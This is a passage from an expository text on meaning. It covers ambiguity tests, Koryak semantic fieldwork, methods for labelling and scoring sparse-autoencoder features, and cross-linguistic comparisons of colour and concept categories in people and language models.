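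The identity test uses shortened clauses, such as "and so did Oliver", which have to repeat the meaning of the clause they depend on. "Morton tossed down his lunch" can mean that he ate it quickly or that he threw it on the ground. With "and so did Oliver" added, either both men ate their lunches or both threw them. If "tossed down" had one general sense, one man could have eaten his lunch and the other thrown his. "Sister" does have one general sense, so in "Ann has a sister, and so does Bea", Ann's sister can be older and Bea's younger.

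The identity test fails when one sense includes the other. Suppose someone who saw a male dog says "I saw a dog, and so did Harold", and Harold saw a female. The sentence is true, but this doesn't show that speakers can mix the two senses of "dog", because both people saw a dog in the general sense. The test always makes such a word look as if it has one sense, so the linguist has to use the breeder's sentence instead.

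Sarcasm and metaphor cause the opposite error. It is hard to hear "Grobman is a real genius, and so is Chomsky" as mocking Grobman and praising Chomsky, so by the identity test "genius" would have a second sense, "idiot". Every metaphor would likewise add a sense to some word. To check, the linguist can write out the second clause in full. "Stan croaked, and then Ollie croaked" can describe a frog impression and a death, given a suitable story, because "croak" really has two senses. With sarcasm, the mixed reading stays hard to hear even when the clause is written out. Zwicky and Sadock suggest that once listeners notice a speaker isn't being sincere, they expect the insincerity to continue. This would explain why a sincere clause can be followed by an insincere one, as when someone states a fact about your father and then adds "and so does your brother" as an insult.

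Forcing two senses onto one use of a word produces a kind of pun called zeugma. If Morton is greedy and Oliver is on hunger strike, "Morton and Oliver tossed down their lunches" sounds like a joke. Zeugma is good evidence that a word has two senses, but some words can be used in two senses at once without it. "Lunch was delicious but took two hours" sounds normal, although "lunch" refers to both the food and the event. Philosophers call this copredication, and *Polysemy and Philosophy* (Liu, 2025) discusses it together with zeugma.

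### Asking about a stated reading

These tests assume that consultants will notice a less obvious sense. Abramovitz and Močnik found in *Using Matching Tasks in Semantic Fieldwork* that this assumption failed for Koryak, a language with several hundred speakers in north-eastern Russia. Sentences with the Koryak verb *ivək* can mean that someone says, thinks, hopes or fears something, or allows that it is possible, but not that someone knows or imagines it.

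The linguists told a consultant a story about a man called Hewngyto. One friend asks him whether his wife is at home making jam. He says he doesn't know, and uses *ivək* with "she's making jam at home". A second friend asks whether she is picking berries in the forest, and he answers in the same way about the berries. The consultant rejected the story because Hewngyto seemed to think two incompatible things. The linguists then asked whether his replies could express the same thought as Russian sentences with *dopuskat'*, "allow for the possibility". She readily agreed and said the story was fine on that reading.

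In this matching task, the consultant hears a description of a situation, a Koryak sentence, and a Russian sentence that states one reading, then decides whether the Koryak sentence can express the same "thought" as the Russian one in that situation. The word "thought" mattered because consultants asked about the same "meaning" tended to translate word for word.

Linguists usually look for a second reading by describing a situation that fits only that reading. If the consultant rejects the sentence, the linguists count the rejection as evidence that the reading doesn't exist. In the jam story, that conclusion would have been wrong. Abramovitz and Močnik compare the case to "The horse raced past the barn fell", which most English speakers reject until someone explains that it is about a horse that somebody raced past the barn.

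A translation would not have revealed the reading either. One consultant accepted a sentence with *ivək* about a man unsure whether God exists, but translated it into Russian as "I think that God exists and I think that he does not exist". She had just rejected a different sentence as a contradiction, so she did not simply tolerate contradictions.

Stating the reading might make consultants too willing to agree, like the Kwak'wala speakers who came to accept almost every sentence Sardinha altered. But the Koryak consultants consistently rejected some readings. For example, one Koryak verb form can mean either "the tree fell" or "a fallen tree". For the same form of "dance", consultants accepted "the child danced" and rejected "a child who has danced". They also produced *ivək* themselves when translating various Russian verbs. A colleague suggested trying the task on a well-studied language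 and comparing the results with ordinary judgments, which would measure how much stating the reading influences people.

A matching task shows that a sentence can have a certain reading, but not which word gives it that reading. To find out, Močnik and Abramovitz tested sentences in which a single *ivək* had to have two readings at once, in *A Variable-Force Variable-Flavor Attitude Verb in Koryak*.

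| What follows or precedes the single *ivək* | Intended reading | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Tatiana is in Novosibirsk" and "she is happy today" | I think the first and hope the second | accepted |
| two people, who have bet on different runners, and "Hewngyto will win" | I hope so and Qotaw fears so | accepted |
| "his students study well" but "they study badly" | the teacher said the first but thought the second | rejected |

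Močnik and Abramovitz conclude from the Tatiana sentence that the idea of hoping comes from the clause after the verb. The noun formed from *ivək* supports this, since it can mean an utterance or a thought but not a hope. A linguist who relied only on the matching task might have wrongly listed "hope" as a sense of the verb.

The teacher sentence, a result Močnik and Abramovitz call preliminary, fits both an analysis with separate senses for "say" and "think" and one with a single meaning. They propose a single meaning with a gap that context fills with either the person's statements or the person's beliefs. Context fills the gap only once per use, so the verb can't mean "say" for one clause and "think" for the other. Both analyses therefore predict that speakers will reject the mixed reading, and zeugma can't tell them apart. English "must" can similarly express a duty or a conclusion from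 evidence, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most semanticists treat words of this kind as having one meaning that depends on context.

### One feature with several meanings

Researchers who label features can make similar mistakes. They may write one gloss for a feature that has several meanings, or give different features the same gloss.

A consultant can reject a mixed reading, but a researcher studying a language model's feature has to judge from the texts that activate it whether it has one meaning or several. *DECODE* presents a tool for making this judgment, which three interpretability experts tried on a dictionary of 16,384 features for Google's model Gemma-2-9b. For each feature, the tool shows texts that activate it, along with labels written by three language models.

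One expert read the suggested label "missing" for a feature, found little of that idea in the texts and marked the feature for further checking. Later, the expert noticed that some of the texts expressed the idea in other words, such as "citation omitted", and decided that the labels were right. This may have been like when the Koryak consultant heard *dopuskat'* and recognised the weaker reading. But the study attributes the change to the expert having read the suggestions before the texts. The other two experts read the texts first and did not change their verdicts in this way. People easily find patterns even in texts picked out by a random direction, so the expert's change of mind is weak evidence that the labels were right. A better test would be to write new passages where something is missing, in unfamiliar wording, and similar passages where nothing is missing, and see which ones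 activate the feature. One of the experts asked for a way to enter such texts.

Based on the experts' judgments, an estimated 43–46% of all the features fell into a category for features with no coherent pattern. The estimate is rough because each expert judged around a hundred features and a classifier extended those judgments to the rest, often incorrectly. It also doesn't measure how many features are ambiguous, since a feature with two clear meanings might also be placed in this category.

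### How researchers score a label

Researchers usually score a label with a detection test. Another language model reads the label and a set of new texts, some that activate the feature and some chosen at random, and guesses which ones activate it. The score is often the average of the model's success rates on the activating texts and on the random texts. In a related test called fuzzing, researchers mark certain tokens in each text, and the model decides whether those tokens activate the feature.

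Suppose a feature is active on the names of months in people's birth dates, and its label is just "months". The test has 50 active texts and 50 random ones. The judge picks all the active texts, but also picks four random texts that mention months in other contexts. It is right on 100% of the active texts and 92% of the random ones, so the label scores 96%, although it omits the birth dates.

Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025) note in *Semantic Regexes* that detection scoring penalizes labels that are too narrow, while slightly broad labels still do well. They also use a test with the opposite bias, in which a model writes new texts to fit the label and the researchers check whether these texts activate the feature. For the label "months", many of the new texts would have nothing to do with birth dates, so the score would fall.

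They also tried to make labels less vague by writing them in a small formal language instead of ordinary English. Each label has to specify whether the feature responds to an exact string, the forms of a word, or a whole category of words, and it can add a context, such as politics. Someone labelling the "coff" feature would have had to choose among the string "coff", forms of the word "coffee", and words related to coffee. These labels scored about as well as ordinary ones and were much shorter.

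Low scores are also hard to interpret, because the label may be poor or the feature may have no clear meaning. *DECODE* compared the experts' judgments with a procedure that used only automatic measures. A later, slower review found no coherent pattern in some features, and the procedure accepted 58% of these as well explained. However, it accepted features with an average score of only 0.35, which is below the 0.5 expected from guessing, so a stricter threshold would probably have accepted fewer of these incoherent features.

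### When 101 features have the same label

Even an accurate, high-scoring label may fit other features equally well. A second feature that is active on months in football fixtures could also be labelled "months" and score 96%. The test compares each feature's texts with random texts, never with the other feature's texts, so it can't show that the label fits both.

McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, examined how often this happens in a public collection of labels that experts wrote by hand for 722 features of two small models, Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M. The experts used only 235 different labels, and 82.1% of the features shared a label with at least one other. "Plural nouns" was the label for 101 features, in 18 different places in the two models. (McCann's separate totals for the two models are 470 and 277, with one duplicate, which doesn't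 add up to 722. The exact figures therefore deserve some caution.)

McCann measures how much a label helps someone work out which feature it belongs to. Finding one feature among N equally likely ones takes log₂ N bits, where each bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question that halves the number of candidates. Someone who learns that the label is a, which n_a features share, still needs log₂ n_a bits. A randomly chosen feature has this label with probability n_a / N. Subtracting the average number of bits still needed from the number needed at the start gives the resolution,

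R = log₂ N − Σ (n_a / N) · log₂ n_a

where the sum is over all the different labels. Suppose a dictionary has only eight features, so that finding one takes three bits.

| Label | Features with this label | Chance of meeting this label | Bits still needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| plural nouns | 4 | 1/2 | 2 |
| months | 2 | 1/4 | 1 |
| coffee | 1 | 1/8 | 0 |
| rabbits | 1 | 1/8 | 0 |

On average, ½ · 2 + ¼ · 1 = 1.25 bits are still needed. The labels therefore supply 3 − 1.25 = 1.75 bits, or 58% of the total.

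Picking out one of McCann's 722 features takes 9.50 bits of information, and the labels provide 6.65 of them, or 70%. Only 129 features, or 18%, had a label that no other feature shared, so the 70% doesn't mean that labels identify 70% of the features. The missing 2.85 bits are equivalent to choosing among about seven features.

These features are not a typical sample of a dictionary, since thirteen of the fifteen most common labels are about singular and plural, and the other two are "she" and "he". Features from such a small area of grammar are especially likely to share labels. But McCann counts "promotes plural verbs" and "predicts plural verbs" as different labels, although they seem to mean the same thing, so the count also misses some sharing.

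The experts knew of some differences that their labels left out. In separate notes, they recorded that one "plural nouns" feature was active in algebra and another in several languages. McCann acknowledges that some shared labels may also be harmless, because a model may represent the same concept in several layers.

McCann generated no new labels, but expects that different features would share a label at least as often if models wrote the labels. This is uncertain, because model-written labels can be much longer. The experts' labels averaged about three words, while one common automatic method that Boggust and colleagues tested produced labels with a median length of 139 characters. Labels that long will rarely be identical, though they may still fail to distinguish similar features. Boggust and colleagues' formal language makes labels for similar features more uniform, which they consider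 an advantage, but it may also make more features share a label.

### Testing a label where two features disagree

McCann proposes a discrimination score, which uses only texts on which two similar features differ. To score the label E of a feature f, the researcher first finds the k features that are active on the most similar sets of texts, measured by the same overlap index that Karne used for Serbian. For each similar feature g, the researcher picks pairs of texts. In each pair, t⁺ activates f but not g, and t⁻ activates g but not f. The judging model sees only the label of f and estimates the probability J that each text activates f. The score is

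S(f) = (1/k) · Σ P[ J(t⁺, E) > J(t⁻, E) ]

where P is the proportion of pairs in which the judge gives the higher probability to t⁺, and the sum is over the k similar features.

The label "months" fits a birth date and a football fixture equally well, so the score should be about 0.5. (The formula counts ties as failures, so if the judge gives both equal probabilities, the score will fall to 0 unless ties count as half.) With the label "months in birth dates", the score should be close to 1. Todorović and colleagues made a similar comparison between *dim* and *yukw dim* in Gitksan. Both can be translated as "will", but they found situations where the consultant accepted only one of them.

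McCann defined this score but did not run it. With eight similar features and four pairs for each, it would take roughly 32 times as much computation as a detection score. McCann also suggests a correction that needs less computation, dividing the detection score by the number of features that share the label. This would divide the score of "plural nouns" by 101, but a labeller could roughly halve that penalty by writing "nouns in the plural" for half of the features.

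Comparisons between similar features are becoming part of the standard for good evidence for a label. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) grade this evidence. They consider it weak if the label rests only on selected texts that activate the feature, and moderate if the label predicts activation on new texts. Stronger evidence comes from counterexamples, from texts that almost fit the label, and from showing that the label separates the feature from similar ones.

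According to the survey, a test should also preserve the property named in the label while other things vary. A feature for a grammatical pattern should stay active when the words change, while a feature for a particular word need not. Karne's comparison of two scripts was such a test. Researchers have also scored labels for dictionaries trained on models that have random weights and so have learned nothing. In several settings, the scores were similar to those for trained models. A high average score therefore doesn't show that the features reflect anything the model learned.

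### Every word beginning with "sta" except "state"

The *DECODE* feature that was active on "station", "static" and "Stanford" but not on "state" shows why researchers should compare similar features. The tool paired features with similar directions and displayed their texts one above the other. The second feature in this pair was active only on "state", and its label, "references to 'state'", was accurate. The expert could see a problem only by comparing the two, because nothing about the meaning of "state" explains the exception.

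In feature splitting, a dictionary divides one concept among several features. Some splits make sense, such as separate features for algebra and calculus. In feature absorption, a feature seems to follow a general concept, but in some cases a more specific feature is active instead. *DECODE* extends this idea to any split with an arbitrary boundary, which it calls incoherent splitting.

The way researchers train sparse autoencoders can cause absorption. Suppose a model represents "begins with sta" by a direction a and "is the word state" by a direction b, both of length 1 and at right angles. Its activation on "station" is a, and its activation on "state" is a + b. A dictionary with one feature for each direction needs both features to rebuild "state", and under the training formula given earlier, the penalty for active features is proportional to 1 + 1 = 2. If the second feature has the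 direction a + b instead, it can rebuild "state" alone, and because that direction has length √2, the penalty falls to about 1.41. Training therefore favours leaving the "sta" feature inactive on "state", although the model still represents that the word begins with "sta".

English speakers do something similar when they use "dog" for canines in general but "bitch" for a female. A linguist who studied only "dog" might not understand why breeders reject the word for some animals. But breeders can still use "dog" in its general sense, whereas the "sta" feature is inactive on "state".

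In the three experts' results, only 57, 18 and 42 of the 16,384 features counted as incoherent splitting. The real number may be higher, because more than half of the cases found in the later review were missing from their results. The tool also compared only features with fairly similar directions, and a dictionary retrained on the same model might divide the words differently.

A detection test would probably miss an exception like "state", since few random texts would contain it. Researchers can look for exceptions by collecting texts that fit the label but don't activate the feature, then checking which similar features are active on them. Such exceptions matter for any monitor that relies on a single feature. Lamsiyah and colleagues warn that, because of splitting and absorption, an inactive feature doesn't show that the model lacks the information. A feature labelled "deception" might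 be active on most lies but inactive on lies about money, because a more specific feature for fraud is active instead.

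## Comparing category boundaries across languages and models

When a model groups things in an unexpected way, researchers need to know whether speakers of any language do the same. Probably no human language has a word for everything that begins with "sta" except "state", but other groupings look odd only to speakers of particular languages. Vietnamese *xanh*, for example, covers both green and blue, so an English speaker who heard it used for grass and then for the sky might wrongly conclude that it has two senses. Linguists study this variation by having speakers of many languages name the same set of things, a method called semantic typology.

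### Turning names into numbers

The linguist first chooses a domain, such as colour, and collects items that cover it without following any one language's categories. Majid calls such a collection an etic grid. It also needs items from neighbouring domains to show where a category ends. Descriptions of other languages and children's mistakes both suggest which distinctions to include. For example, Majid's group noticed that children confuse verbs for breaking with verbs for opening, so they looked at opening and peeling as possible neighbours of cutting and breaking.

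Speakers then describe each item in their own words, after a few practice items. They may misread a drawing. In one, an apple lies inside a ring, and a speaker who takes the ring for a plate might say the apple is "on" it. A linguist who didn't notice the mistake would conclude that the language divides "in" from "on" in an unusual place. Majid also advises collecting all the free descriptions before asking whether other words would fit. When William Labov had people name drawings of cups and mugs freely, their answers formed a regular scale, but their judgments about whether a drawing could be called a cup were much messier.

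To compare languages, the linguist records only which items share a word, not the words themselves. One simple measure of the similarity of two items is the proportion of speakers who used the same word for both. Suppose four speakers of each of three invented languages describe four clips: a knife slicing a carrot, hands snapping a stick, a hammer smashing a plate and hands tearing cloth.

| Pair of clips | Language A | Language B | Language C |
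| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| carrot and stick | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| carrot and plate | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| carrot and cloth | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| stick and plate | 1 | 0.75 | 0 |
| stick and cloth | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| plate and cloth | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In language A, everyone uses one verb for the stick and the plate, and two of the four speakers use the carrot verb for the cloth as well. Speakers of C have one verb for damage done with a tool and another for damage done with bare hands. The correlation between two columns a and b, with averages ā and b̄, is

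r = Σ(a − ā)(b − b̄) / √(Σ(a − ā)² · Σ(b − b̄)²)

The correlation is 1 if the columns rise and fall together exactly, and negative if one tends to be high where the other is low. The linguist can use it to compare the three languages without translating any verbs. For A and B, it is 0.625 / √(0.875 × 0.458), or about 0.99. For A and C, it is −0.46.

### Colours, places and broken plates

Brent Berlin and Paul Kay made the method famous with *Basic Color Terms* (1969). They asked speakers of 20 languages to name chips from a standard colour chart and mark the best examples of each colour word, and added published descriptions of 78 more languages. They proposed that languages draw on eleven basic categories and acquire them in a partly fixed order. A language with only two basic terms divides light colours from dark ones, and a language with three also has a term for red. Most of the speakers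 they interviewed lived near San Francisco and also spoke English, which could have made their answers more alike.

The World Color Survey answered that objection by collecting names for 330 colour chips from speakers of 110 languages in non-industrialised societies. The centres of colour categories tend to fall in similar parts of the chart across these languages, but the number of categories and their boundaries vary widely.

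The chart itself may impose a category, since some languages have no word for "colour". In Arrernte, colour words belong to a larger class of words for the surfaces of things. But when Arrernte speakers heard a colour word and said the first word that came to mind, they usually named another colour. Majid takes this as evidence that the speakers, and not only the linguist, group these words together. Colour words in some other languages also describe texture or succulence, which painted chips cannot show.

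To compare words for spatial relations, linguists use 71 line drawings by Melissa Bowerman and Eric Pederson, in which one object is in, on, under or otherwise near another. English speakers use "on" for a cup on a table, a picture on a wall and a ring on a finger, whereas Dutch speakers use *op*, *aan* and *om*. In 2003, Stephen Levinson, Sérgio Meira and colleagues used these drawings to compare nine unrelated languages. The categories differed too much for "in" and "on" to be concepts that every language names, but they tended to cover compact groups of similar scenes, and some of these groups had their own word in many languages.

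In *The cross-linguistic categorization of everyday events* (2008), Majid, James Boster and Bowerman reported how speakers of 28 languages described 61 clips, mostly of people cutting, breaking and tearing things. The languages differed in how many verbs they had and where the boundaries between them fell, but statistical analysis showed that they used largely the same dimensions to distinguish events. The most important dimension was how predictable the place of separation is. Predictability is high when someone cuts a carrot with a knife and low when someone hits a plate with a hammer. By this evidence, language C would be unusual, because a verb for everything done with a tool would ignore this dimension.

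### Which people to compare a model with

Suppose a model names the four clips exactly as speakers of C do. It would score 1 compared with C but −0.46 compared with A, so researchers who used only A would see a model that seems to have no human-like categories. To find out whether a model's categories are human-like, researchers should therefore compare it with many languages and check whether the model differs from those languages more than they differ from one another.

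Comparing a model's categories with those of English shows whether English readers will understand its words as it uses them. If a model writing in English uses "blue" as Vietnamese speakers use *xanh*, for both blue and green, its category exists in a human language, but English readers will misunderstand it. An English gloss of a model's category therefore has to use a word with the same boundaries or state where the boundaries differ.

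Variation among languages also has limits, and colour researchers have proposed an explanation for them. Suppose a speaker sees a colour and names it, and a listener has to work out the colour from the word. A single word for everything would be easy to use but tell the listener nothing. A separate word for each of the 330 chips would be precise, but each choice of word would carry up to log₂ 330, or about 8.4, bits. The theory, called the information bottleneck, holds that a good set of words makes this quantity small:

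F = I(M;W) − β · I(W;U)

Complexity, I(M;W), is the information that the words W carry about what the speaker has in mind, M. Accuracy, I(W;U), is the information they carry about the actual colour, U. β sets the weight given to accuracy relative to complexity. In *Efficient human-like semantic representations via the Information Bottleneck principle*, Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018) found that colour naming across languages comes close to the best possible trade-off between the two, and that differences in β alone account for much of the variation between languages.

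### Models name the colour chips

Imel and Zaslavsky (2025), in *Evolution and Compression in LLMs*, had 39 models name the 330 chips using a fixed list of English colour terms. The models received each colour as red, green and blue values, and those that accept images also received a coloured square. The models varied widely, and many made fewer distinctions than English speakers do. Gemini 2.0 and the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 came close to English speakers' naming, while Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, did not.

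Two models, from the Olmo and Qwen families, grouped the colours more like speakers of some of the small languages in the World Color Survey than like English speakers. Imel and Zaslavsky suggest that such models may have human-like colour categories even though they do not reproduce the English ones. The models can hardly have learned these groupings by imitation, since very little text exists in those languages. But with 110 languages to choose from, a crude grouping may resemble one of them by chance, so the finding needs a comparison with equally simple random groupings.

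Imel and Zaslavsky also gave the models the same colours in CIELAB, a numbering system in which colours that look similar to people have similar numbers. Every model then did poorly at matching English, whereas the way people name a colour they see doesn't depend on how a computer numbers it. The models' success with the red, green and blue numbers may be largely due to web pages and programs that list those numbers beside colour names. For the larger models, showing the colours as images didn't help, and sometimes made the results worse.

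To find out whether models would develop such categories without English words, Imel and Zaslavsky adapted a 2013 experiment by Jing Xu, Mike Dowman and Thomas Griffiths, in which a person learned made-up colour words from examples and then labelled all 330 chips. Some of those labels became the examples for the next person, and so on for 13 generations. The first labels were random, but later sets looked more and more like real colour vocabularies. Imel and Zaslavsky replaced the people with four of the models that had done best at naming, and referred to the three numbers only as "features".

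All four models moved towards efficient systems, usually within about four generations. Gemini developed systems across the whole range of complexity found in human languages, while the others settled on simpler ones. This may reflect how many examples a model can use at once, since the version with 14 words required learning from 84 examples. Imel and Zaslavsky also shifted the hues of each final system around the colour chart. For Gemini, this clearly reduced both efficiency and resemblance to human languages, so its categories did more than divide the chart into neat blocks. The result was less clear for the other three models.

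This is good evidence that Gemini did more than repeat English colour names, but weaker evidence that it generally tends to form efficient categories, because a model can probably recognise three numbers between 0 and 1 as a colour. When Imel and Zaslavsky tried the experiment with circles that varied in size and in the angle of a spoke, Gemini had trouble when given them as pairs of numbers, but developed compact categories when shown pictures.

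More recent work has tested models that handle both images and text. *Color Names in Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that the models' colour names match people's for typical colours but much less for others, and that the models may name the same colour differently on different objects. English speakers do this too, as when they call orange hair "red". *Human-AI Perceptual Alignment by Playing Hues and Cues* (2026) compares where people and models place words on a grid of colours. People agreed with one another about as strongly on "apple" as on "banana". The models put "banana" among the yellows, but put "apple", "toad" and "axolotl" on the same blue square, which the study interprets as a default answer rather than a mistaken association. Majid warns that tired speakers can similarly get stuck on a few responses during fieldwork.

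A colour chart also doesn't show how people choose words in conversation. Vietnamese *xanh*, which covers both blue and green, may be enough to distinguish a blue pen from a red one, but not from a green one. *Modeling Human-Like Color Naming Behavior in Context* (2026) criticises earlier models for giving each region of the chart a single name and ignoring such choices. Fieldworkers can elicit these choices with a game Majid describes, in which one speaker describes an item so that another, behind a screen, can find it.

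### Different names for similar things

A model that named everything as a person does might still not have the same concepts. In *Knowing versus Naming* (1999), Barbara Malt, Steven Sloman and colleagues had speakers of American English, Argentinean Spanish and Mandarin Chinese name 60 ordinary containers, such as bottles and jars, and sort them by similarity. The three groups named the containers quite differently but largely agreed on which ones were alike. Names depend partly on local habit, so people may call a new kind of plastic container a "bottle" because it replaced a glass bottle.

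Names and similarity judgments can follow different patterns, so evidence about one isn't enough to establish the other. This holds even when naming is efficient. *Semantic categories of artifacts and animals reflect efficient coding* (2019) found that Dutch and French names for containers, which overlap and vary between speakers, are also close to the best trade-off between complexity and accuracy. A model could therefore name things efficiently, and even exactly as Dutch speakers do, but differ from those speakers in which things it treats as similar.

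### Which of these three doesn't belong?

Du, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, directly compared similarity judgments from models and people. They gave each model three objects at a time and asked which was the odd one out. The 1,854 objects form about 1.06 billion possible sets of three, so they used 4.7 million sets, matching the number of judgments that earlier researchers had collected from people. They gave descriptions of the objects to GPT-3.5 and pictures to Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, both now very old models.

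From these choices, a statistical method gave each object i a list of 66 weights, xᵢ, none of them negative. It predicts that the chance of choosing k as the odd one out from i, j and k is

P(k) = exp(xᵢ·xⱼ) / [exp(xᵢ·xⱼ) + exp(xᵢ·xₖ) + exp(xⱼ·xₖ)]

so k is the likely choice if i and j have high weights in the same places. Du and colleagues then looked at the objects with the highest weight in each place and gave it a label, such as "animal-related". The weights predicted 56.7% of GPT-3.5's choices on new sets, 63.4% of Gemini's and 64.1% of people's, where guessing would get 33.3%.

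Of the models' 66 dimensions each, 31 of GPT-3.5's and 42 of Gemini's correlated above 0.4 with a human one. That is a fairly loose standard, since a feature that tracked a human concept only this well would make many mistakes. People had dimensions for red, white and black that both models lacked, while the models had narrower ones for vegetables and frozen treats.

The missing dimension shows that the models seldom relied on colour when nobody mentioned it, not that they had no concept of red. GPT-3.5 read general descriptions that often didn't mention colour, and Du and colleagues found that its choices became more human-like when it read descriptions of the particular pictures. Asking a model to pay attention to an attribute such as redness also brought its choices closer to people's. Google DeepMind (2025) has since used human odd-one-out judgments to reorganise a vision model's categories.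 A model trained this way has to be tested on judgments it hasn't seen.

### Concepts of smell and movement

Odd-one-out choices mix many properties. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) asked about each property separately in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*. They compared people's ratings of about 4,442 words with those of GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM and Gemini. Seven scales covered properties such as how pleasant, exciting or large a thing is. Six more covered the senses, and five covered experience through parts of the body, such as how much a person experiences a flower through actions of the torso.

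People also disagree, so Xu and colleagues compared agreement between a model and a person with agreement between two people. They counted the cases where they found no evidence that the model agreed with a person less than another person did.

| Kind of property | Scales | All four models | GPT-4 alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| not tied to a sense or body part | 7 | 16 of 28 | 7 of 7 |
| sensory | 6 | 4 of 24 | 4 of 6 |
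| movement of a body part | 5 | 2 of 20 | 2 of 5 |

They also combined the scales. "Pasta" and "rose" may get similar ratings for smell, but "pasta" is much closer to "noodles" once taste and appearance count too. For each kind of property, they measured the distance between every pair of words and correlated the model's distances with each person's. Models again matched people best on properties not tied to the senses or the body.

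GPT-4 and Gemini, which were trained on images, agreed with people on visual properties better than GPT-3.5 and PaLM, the text-only models from the same companies. How closely a property was connected to vision explained 70% of the variation in how much agreement improved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, but only 26% from PaLM to Gemini. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 aren't a minimal pair, because they differ in much more than training on images, but a general improvement wouldn't obviously favour visual properties.

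A model can still learn a lot from text alone. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) found that concepts formed from text predicted people's judgments and resembled patterns of brain activity. Xu and colleagues also cite studies in which people born blind understood colour words much as sighted people do. So a model's poor ratings for the torso are a reason to test glosses about movement more carefully, but little reason to doubt glosses about coffee.

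### Robins, penguins and compression

Categories have internal structure as well as boundaries. Most people think a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) took 1,049 items in 34 categories from classic typicality experiments by Eleanor Rosch and others, and looked for the same structure inside more than 40 models.

The researchers first grouped the models' vectors for the items automatically and compared the groups with the human categories. On a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, models typically reached about 0.55 in their best layer. BERT-large, which has only 340 million parameters, scored 0.60. The researchers then measured how close each item's vector was to the vector for its category, such as "robin" to "bird". For most models, the correlation between this closeness and people's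 typicality ratings was below 0.2.

The main typicality results used the vectors that a model looks up before it processes any context, so they don't show that those models would call a penguin a typical bird. In another small model, Qwen2-VL, Du and colleagues found that similarities based on the model's answers had a correlation of 0.70 with human ones, while similarities based on its vectors reached only 0.42. For Llama 3.1 the figures were almost equal, at 0.51 and 0.49. A weak match between vectors and human judgments may therefore mean that the researchers measured distance in the wrong layer or in the wrong way.

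Shani and colleagues also concluded that models compress concepts more efficiently than people do, which seems to conflict with the finding that human colour words are close to optimal. Their score adds two quantities, and a lower total is better:

L = I(X;C) + β · (average squared distance of an item from the centre of its group)

The first measure is the information that a group C gives about which item X is meant, calculated in the same way as McCann's measure of how much a label narrows down the features. The second measures distances between vectors. The automatic method forms groups by making those same distances small, so its groups had an advantage over human categories from the start. Zaslavsky and colleagues measured accuracy in a space designed to reflect how people see colours, so the two results are compatible. The lower score is weak evidence that models sacrifice meaning for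 efficiency.

### Matching without labels

All these comparisons assume that the researcher knows which item on one side corresponds to which on the other. Without that knowledge, the distances between items may be enough to recover it. The method is called Gromov-Wasserstein matching, and *Probing the link between vision and language in material perception* gives the formula:

GWD = min over Γ of Σ (Dᵢⱼ − D′ₖₗ)² · Γᵢₖ · Γⱼₗ

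Dᵢⱼ is the distance between items i and j on one side, D′ₖₗ is the distance between k and l on the other, and Γᵢₖ is how much of item i the method assigns to item k. The sum is small if the method assigns items that are close together on one side to items that are close together on the other.

Suppose speakers of the toy language judge the hen and the rabbit to be 2 units apart, the rabbit and the stone 5, and the hen and the stone 6. A model has three internal states with the same distances between them, but nobody knows which state corresponds to which object. There are six ways to match the states to the objects. For each one, the last column gives the sum of the squared differences between the speakers' distances and the model's across the three pairs.

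| Matches for the hen, rabbit and stone | Distances to compare with 2, 5 and 6 | Total mismatch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| hen, rabbit, stone | 2, 5, 6 | 0 |
| rabbit, hen, stone | 2, 6, 5 | 2 |
| stone, rabbit, hen | 5, 2, 6 | 18 |
| rabbit, stone, hen | 5, 6, 2 | 26 |
| stone, hen, rabbit | 6, 2, 5 | 26 |
| hen, stone, rabbit | 6, 5, 2 | 32 |

Only the correct match has a mismatch of zero. If all three distances were equal, all six matches would fit perfectly, and if the stone were equally far from the hen and the rabbit, two would. In general, a structure has a single perfect match only if no rearrangement of its items preserves all the distances. Real measurements contain errors, so the best match must also have a clearly smaller mismatch than the next best. Here, swapping the hen and the rabbit gives a mismatch of only 2, so slightly inaccurate judgments could make the swapped match look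 correct.

Twelve hues spaced evenly around a circle would have 24 perfect matches, because one can turn the circle to twelve positions and flip it over in each. Human colour space is less regular. Shifting the hues of Gemini's colour system made it less efficient, which would not have happened if every part of the circle were alike.

This weakens the argument that one can remap what every word refers to without changing the truth of any sentence. If the distances have to stay the same, the toy language's five remapped glosses all fail. Putnam's reply about "causes" is no more convincing when applied to "similar", because distances between activations are measurements. Matching doesn't help rule out rival interpretations that count things differently, since rabbit stages resemble hen stages about as much as rabbits resemble hens. It could also pair two unrelated sets of concepts that happen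 to share a structure, though this is less likely when the structure is larger and more irregular.

Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2024), in *Gromov–Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures*, tried to match similarity judgments of 93 colours without using labels. They matched the judgments of people with typical colour vision to those of GPT-4 quite well, and to those of GPT-3.5 less well. Simple distances between colour coordinates had a reasonably high correlation with people's judgments but could not be matched to them without labels. A correlation can be high because red is far from green in both sets, even if neighbouring shades are in the wrong order. Similarly, in the study of materials, people's judgments by eye matched their descriptions by broad category but not item by item.

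### Translating between models without a dictionary

For larger collections, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, trained a network to translate between models that turn a whole text into one vector. They trained it on a million vectors from each of two models, with no text represented in both sets. The training rewarded translations that resembled the other model's vectors and preserved the distances between texts. It also required a vector translated to the other model and back to return nearly unchanged.

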